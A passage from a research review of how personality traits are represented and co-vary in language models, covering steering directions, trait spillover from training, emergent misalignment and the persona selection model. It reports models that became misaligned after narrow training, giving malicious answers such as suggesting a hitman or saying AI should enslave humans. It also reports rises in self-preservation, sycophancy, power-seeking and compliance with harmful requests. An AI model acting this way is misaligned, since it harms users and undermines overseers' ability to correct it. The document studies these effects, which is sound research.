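The near-zero cosines that Frising and Balcells found could mean that the network represents the traits separately, or they could come from noise. Before the regression, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score. A ten-item scale has only 41 possible scores, so they estimated each direction, which has thousands of components, from at most 41 averages. Many directions would fit equally well, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since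 the directions also worked on adjectives and were reasonably similar when extracted from different parts of the text.

Directions that predict a trait well may not control it well. Frising and Balcells found that steering changed which statements about extraversion the model chose, but not when the prompt already described a character, and that it had little effect on longer answers. However, they added the direction only at the last word of the prompt. Blas and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer and found strong effects.

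Blas and colleagues also compared directions from averages with directions from classifiers similar to regression. The source of the activations mattered more than how the directions were calculated. Averages of activations for whole statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of the comparisons on written answers. Averages of activations for the words "Yes" and "No" had the strongest effect in only 1.2%, no better than the classifiers, which used the same "Yes" and "No" activations.

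Later processing can change the overlap again. Bhandari and colleagues reduced their five directions to a few shared components before steering, which can make separate traits overlap because five directions cannot all be perpendicular in fewer than five dimensions. Steering Llama 3 8B still produced an average difference of 2.6 points on a five-point scale between high and low settings. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Bhandari and others found that the Big Five directions depend on one another, and that geometric independence does not guarantee independent effects on behavior.

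One remedy is to balance the examples, so that kind people are unreliable as often as they are reliable. The stories that Suh and colleagues used would be suitable because they include every combination of high and low Big Five traits. Balancing is harder when the model produces its own examples. If a model told to be calm always writes dependable answers, the correlation comes from the model, and removing it would remove part of what the researcher wants to study.

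### Facets and combinations

There is less evidence about levels below the domains. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the facets, because they wrote 500 pairs of high and low reactions per domain and divided them evenly among its six NEO PI-R facets (83 or 84 pairs each). The extraversion feature was active in 429 of the 500 high reactions. Five facets would provide at most 420 of these reactions, so the feature must respond to all six. By the same reasoning, the conscientiousness feature (347) responds to at least five facets, the neuroticism feature (322) to at least four, and the openness (234) and agreeableness (202) features to at least three.

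This suggests that a model can represent all or most of a domain with a single feature, but it does not show that facets lack features of their own. Zhang and colleagues kept only features that were active in at least 80 more reactions on one side than on the other. A feature for a single facet would have to distinguish nearly all of that facet's 83 or 84 pairs to pass, so their search was almost certain to miss narrow features.

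Many of Geng and colleagues' 385 scales are about as narrow as facets. Analyzing them could show whether scales for orderliness and hard work form a group within conscientiousness, as DeYoung and colleagues found in people. So far, analysis has concentrated on the two largest components.

A hierarchy also raises the question of whether a broad trait is just the sum of its parts. Zai and colleagues studied a similar question using Jung's eight psychological functions, which are ways of noticing things and making judgments. They extracted a direction for a combination of two functions by comparing the ten characters with the highest combined score to the ten with the lowest, then tried to reconstruct it from the directions for the individual functions. Across 12 combinations in three models, the directions for the two matching functions reconstructed the combined direction better than unrelated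 pairs did, but left a substantial part of it unexplained.

If the same were true of the Big Five, adding the directions for agreeableness, conscientiousness and calmness would not fully reproduce a direction for stability. The unexplained part might be specific to the combination, but with only ten characters in each group, it also contains noise and the characters' peculiarities. To separate these, researchers could extract the combined direction from two different sets of characters and see how well the results agree.

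### Shared meaning or a common cause

Overlap in the traits' meanings explains most of these findings. All the directions come from text that expresses traits, and a single act often expresses several, as Romer and Revelle argued about ratings of people. Activations for kind answers will therefore partly represent reliability, even if nothing else connects the two traits. The same overlap explains why Qwen's directions match human impressions of characters and why "calm" lies close to "dependable".

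A common cause of behavior should also link acts that have little meaning in common, such as comforting a user and checking a calculation. If steering a model toward kindness made it check its calculations more often, the effect would be hard to explain by the words used to describe kindness. Ratings of how conscientious an answer sounds are much weaker evidence, because the rater may infer conscientiousness from kindness. The skill tests that Zhang and colleagues used come closer to the evidence needed, but many of them still concern social situations in which several traits are relevant at once.

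In a language model, however, shared meaning between trait words can cause the traits to occur together in the model's behavior. A model may use the same activations to understand a kind character and to behave like one. If those activations also represent reliability, pushing the model toward kindness could make its own work more reliable. A person, by contrast, can believe that kind people are reliable without becoming more reliable when she is kind.

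Testing this requires removing the shared direction as well as strengthening it. A researcher could give a model many prompts, confirm that its kindness and reliability rise and fall together, and then remove the shared direction from its activations. If the correlation disappeared while the model could still show each trait separately, the direction would be a good candidate for a common cause. If the correlation remained, the overlap would probably reflect how the model represents the two ideas rather than what causes its behavior.

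## What training one trait does to the others

Steering changes a model only while a researcher keeps adding the direction. Training changes the weights, so its effects last, and developers use it to give their assistants a character. Training a model to be more cooperative may also change other traits. This side effect, called spillover, helps researchers test whether traits share a mechanism, because they know which trait the training targeted.

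### Inducing 24 traits one at a time

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover most systematically. Their 24 traits include narcissism, agreeableness, power-seeking, sycophancy, honesty-humility and claiming to be sentient. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and induced each trait through instructions, examples in the prompt, supervised training on sample answers or reinforcement learning.

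After each run, another language model scored the altered model's answers to at least 100 new questions per trait, covering all 24 traits. Spillover is the change in a trait's average score, measured in standard deviations of the scores for individual answers. For example, a spillover of 0.5 from narcissism training onto power-seeking means that the model's answers became, on average, half a standard deviation more power-seeking.

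The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait hardly changed. In the rest, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one. Runs that changed the intended trait more also tended to have more spillover (r = .45).

### Three factors

The factor analysis counted each altered version of a model as one individual, which gave 73 to 89 individuals per model. It used the 19 traits closest to human personality and found three factors. The short names in the table are descriptive labels.

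| Factor | Positive loadings | Negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism .86, claiming superintelligence .85, risk-taking .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73, claiming sentience .54, acquiring resources .51 | None |
| Care | Agreeableness .88, caring about the user .83, caring about animals .59, virtue ethics .50 | Punitiveness −.68, spitefulness −.44, neuroticism −.43 |
| Integrity | Honesty-humility .92, cooperation .78, rule-based ethics .75 | None |

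Together they account for about half the variance. Care combines agreeableness with low neuroticism, as the metatrait stability does. Stability also includes conscientiousness, but the study can't test that part because conscientiousness isn't among its 19 traits. It can't test the other metatrait, plasticity, because the traits also leave out extraversion and openness.

The factors matched closely between every pair of models, with congruences of at least .92, while shuffled data seldom produced congruences above .58. However, the models are not independent. They received the same example answers and instructions, the same judge scored them, and one is the base version of another. The examples could have produced some of the shared structure. The number of factors is less certain than their content. A standard test suggested three factors for two of the models and four for Nemotron, but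 just one or two when the researchers included only supervised training.

Hunter and colleagues used an orthogonal rotation, so their analysis could not show a level above the three factors, but an oblique rotation of the same data could. If a general factor ran from good to bad character, care and integrity should correlate positively with each other and negatively with grandiosity.

### Predictions from human psychology

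The researchers also tested whether human trait correlations predict spillover. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of the human literature and had it predict the spillover between every pair of traits. The predictions correlated .32 with the spillover from supervised training, and .41 for the pairs most strongly related in humans. For comparison, the spillover in any two of the three models correlated .69 on average. Human psychology therefore has some predictive value, although the result also depends on how well Claude turned the literature into numbers.

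Cooperation was one of the clearest failures to reproduce the human pattern. Cooperative people tend to be kind, but supervised training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, raised punitiveness by 0.62 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. A cooperative model might help with harmful requests because it goes along with whatever users want, but that would not explain why it became more punitive.

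Training other harmless-looking traits also had worrying side effects. Training a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10, and training for rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

### Drift toward the base model

Some of the strange effects of training for cooperation may have little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects of supervised training for all the other traits and called the result drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift lowered caring about the user by 0.99 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Cooperation training had a smaller effect on caring and a somewhat larger one on compliance. The comparison is rough because the cooperation figures are averages over three models, but it suggests that many kinds of training would have made the model less caring and more compliant.

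Drift alone predicted the spillover from supervised training at .58. Always predicting the average effect, regardless of which trait a run was meant to change, would therefore work much better than relying on human psychology.

The likely cause is that new training undoes part of post-training. Qwen3.5-9B's drift across the 24 traits correlated .88 with how its base model differs from it, and .72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. They also trained the models on neutral examples not meant to induce any trait. Qwen3.5-9B again became less caring and more compliant, but only about a third as much as it did after trait training. The other two thirds may have a different cause, because many of the 24 traits are malevolent, and training a model to be spiteful or narcissistic could make it less caring without undoing post-training.

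### Do the factors behave like common causes?

If a factor is a common cause of its traits, training one trait should either change the others in proportion to their loadings or leave them alone. It should not move any of them in the opposite direction to the one their loadings predict.

Cooperation training roughly fits this pattern for the care factor. Agreeableness and caring about the user fell together while punitiveness rose, as expected if the training lowered care. Training for virtue ethics does not fit, because virtue ethics loads .50 on care and spitefulness loads −.44, so the training should have lowered spitefulness or left it unchanged. Instead, spitefulness rose by 0.56, increasing in all three models. Drift is a poor explanation, since training for narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources hardly changed spitefulness.

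Spillover from supervised training was also lopsided. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Overall, one trait's effect on another predicted the reverse effect at just .18. Random error can't explain this, because the same spillover was predictable at .71 from the other two models.

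Training two traits that share a common cause may not affect each other equally, since one set of examples might change the shared factor while another teaches only a specific trait. Drift also makes the effects less symmetric. If all training made a model less caring and had no other side effects, honesty training would affect caring, but caring training would not affect honesty.

The example answers may be another reason. A spiteful answer might include a threat, which also shows a desire for power, but a power-hungry answer need not be spiteful. Hunter and colleagues removed questions that revealed several traits, but concede that their examples never show one trait alone, so they can't separate the effects of the examples from those of connections inside the model.

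Reinforcement learning avoids some of this problem because it rewards the model's own answers instead of supplying new ones. Its spillover was much more symmetric (.56), which suggests that the examples caused part of the asymmetry. But spillover under the two methods correlated only .42. If two traits shared a mechanism, raising one should affect the other similarly under both methods. The three factors come from all four methods together, so they may describe an average of several different patterns.

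The researchers found little sign of the behavioral factors inside the network. In an earlier version of the study, they measured how training for each of 24 traits shifted a model's activations. About half of each shift was common to all the traits. With this common part removed, traits that were opposites in behavior did not have opposite shifts, and only one of the six behavioral factors found in that version, empathy, appeared in the shifts more clearly than chance would predict.

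These results are hard to reconcile with three common causes. They fit better with a mixture of overlapping examples, drift and some real links between particular traits.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one kind of harmful example can also make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband and saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

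The trained model gave malicious answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, compared with never before training. GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 6% on a broader set of 48.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code. The effect also occurred in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training.

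The spread from one topic to another is surprisingly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. They converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of topics, the converted rates from all five models lay close to a straight line.

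Training only some of a model's layers changed the slope of the line. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was .63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and .37 when they trained only the last three. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself advice that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the flatter one. Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers they trained. How widely a change spreads therefore depends on both the trait and which layers the researchers train.

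### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that training GPT-4o to give wrong advice on any one of several subjects, including health, law and cars, made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training, and steered with each to find the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment.

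One of the ten features, called the toxic persona, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

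In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tested whether the trained models depend on shared parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's reduced misaligned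 answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, while replacing random heads had no such effect. The reduction was smaller in the medical model, from 38.9% to 22.9%. These tests used only nine questions, but the overlap among the heads is far too large to be due to chance.

Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a small set of directions by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model's activations as it processed identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one as reckless and one as cautious. Removing these directions throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

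This is close to the test called for in the previous section. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training examples, so the model may need them to learn to give bad advice at all, not just to spread it to other topics. To show that the directions link separate traits, a researcher would have to break the link while leaving each trait intact.

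### A general factor or a change of character?

Emergent misalignment is the best candidate so far for a general factor with a known mechanism. One internal change affects many kinds of behavior, and researchers can produce or suppress that change. Nadaf's result is especially suggestive because recklessness is close to low conscientiousness, yet the resulting answers were malicious, which points to low agreeableness. But a "dangerously reckless" speaker also disregards other people's safety, so the two traits already overlap in his descriptions.

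Narrow training can also improve a model's behavior more broadly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which nearly eliminated its misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well.

Still, these experiments mostly measured harmful answers. A general factor of personality should also make a model calmer, more diligent and more outgoing, but the experiments don't show this. Harmfulness also isn't a single dimension. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. Training on different kinds of wrong advice produced different mixtures of bad behavior, and none matched the effect of a single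 feature.

A model that switches between characters could also appear to have a general factor. Suppose the model answers as a villain 20% of the time and as its usual self otherwise. The villain scores three standard deviations lower on both kindness and honesty, but within each character the two traits are unrelated. Across all answers, the traits would correlate at .59. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though the only thing that varies by degree is how often the villain appears.

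The distribution of scores, unlike the average misalignment rate, could distinguish a change in a general factor from a switch. A change in the factor should make most answers somewhat worse, whereas a switch should leave most of them normal and make some much worse.

Some evidence supports a switch between characters. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad advice, the models sometimes mentioned another character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. The quick recovery after about 120 good examples also suggests that the usual character was still available.

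*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models also became worse at playing characters. Their answers to the same question varied more even when they played the same persona, and they portrayed the personas less precisely. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to combine a shift toward several kinds of bad character with some damage to the model's ability to play any character consistently.

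### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a general explanation of why traits change together. On this account, a language model learns many characters from ordinary text, and each example in later training is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Training on an answer gives more weight to characters who would have written it and less to those who would not. The Assistant's other traits then shift toward those of the characters that gained weight.

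On this account, traits have a common cause, which is the model's estimate of which character it is playing rather than another trait. The side effects of training should therefore depend on the context. Writing insecure code for someone who asked for it is no sign of malice, so training a model to do this should not make it malicious. This matches the result with GPT-4o.

The theory also explains some odd cases. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. The two behaviors have almost nothing in common except that a person from that period would show both.

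### Could it have predicted the results?

A commenter on the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not evil, so a model trained on such code might have become incompetent but stayed kind. The post's author replied that the training examples look deliberate, because the model fills in only a few lines and always adds a vulnerability.

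Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, and that in tasks like these the careless ones write insecure code half the time and the malicious ones 90% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). After 12 examples the odds are about even, and after 20 they are more than 100 to 1 in favor of malice.

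But the same arithmetic shows that training is not just weighing evidence. After 6,000 examples, the model should be almost certain that it is playing a malicious character, yet GPT-4o gave malicious answers to only 20% of the selected questions. A malicious character might hide its intentions most of the time, but the low rate could also mean that training only partly changes the model's estimate. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat training purely as an update on evidence.

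### Evidence for and against the theory

The persona features support the theory because they respond to fictional villains in ordinary text and also control the trained model's behavior. Other features also survive post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the activations of base models as from those of post-trained models. This is weak evidence for the theory, since a model could keep its old concepts and still acquire a character in some other way.

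The spillover study gives more mixed support. If training selects a character, telling a model to play that character should have similar side effects. Spillover from system prompts predicted spillover from supervised training fairly well (.58), but drift, which takes no account of the intended trait, predicted it equally well. Hunter and colleagues also had Claude forecast spillover under several theories, including a version of the persona selection model. None of these forecasts was clearly better than Claude's forecasts without a theory, which correlated about .35 with the results. The researchers consider the persona selection model right in direction but far from complete, partly because it does not explain why spillover depends so much on the method.

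One of the theory's best predictions also failed in a smaller model. When Nadaf compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as educational, the educational version led to at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). The rates are low, and smaller models may be worse at inferring intent, so this does not undermine the result with GPT-4o. But it suggests the theory may work better for some models than for others.

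A fairer test would base its predictions on the ratings of fictional characters that Geng and colleagues compared with Qwen's trait directions. The theory concerns characters in text, but Hunter and colleagues based their predictions on trait correlations in real people. If the theory is right, the character ratings should predict spillover better than human personality data do, especially for traits such as spitefulness, which may accompany other vices more often in stories than in life.

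Some of a trained model's preferences also appear outside the Assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished message in which a user promised it a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The model gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%, whereas across many such messages its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the network has acquired preferences of its own. If the network has its own preferences, even a complete description of the Assistant's traits would not fully describe the model.
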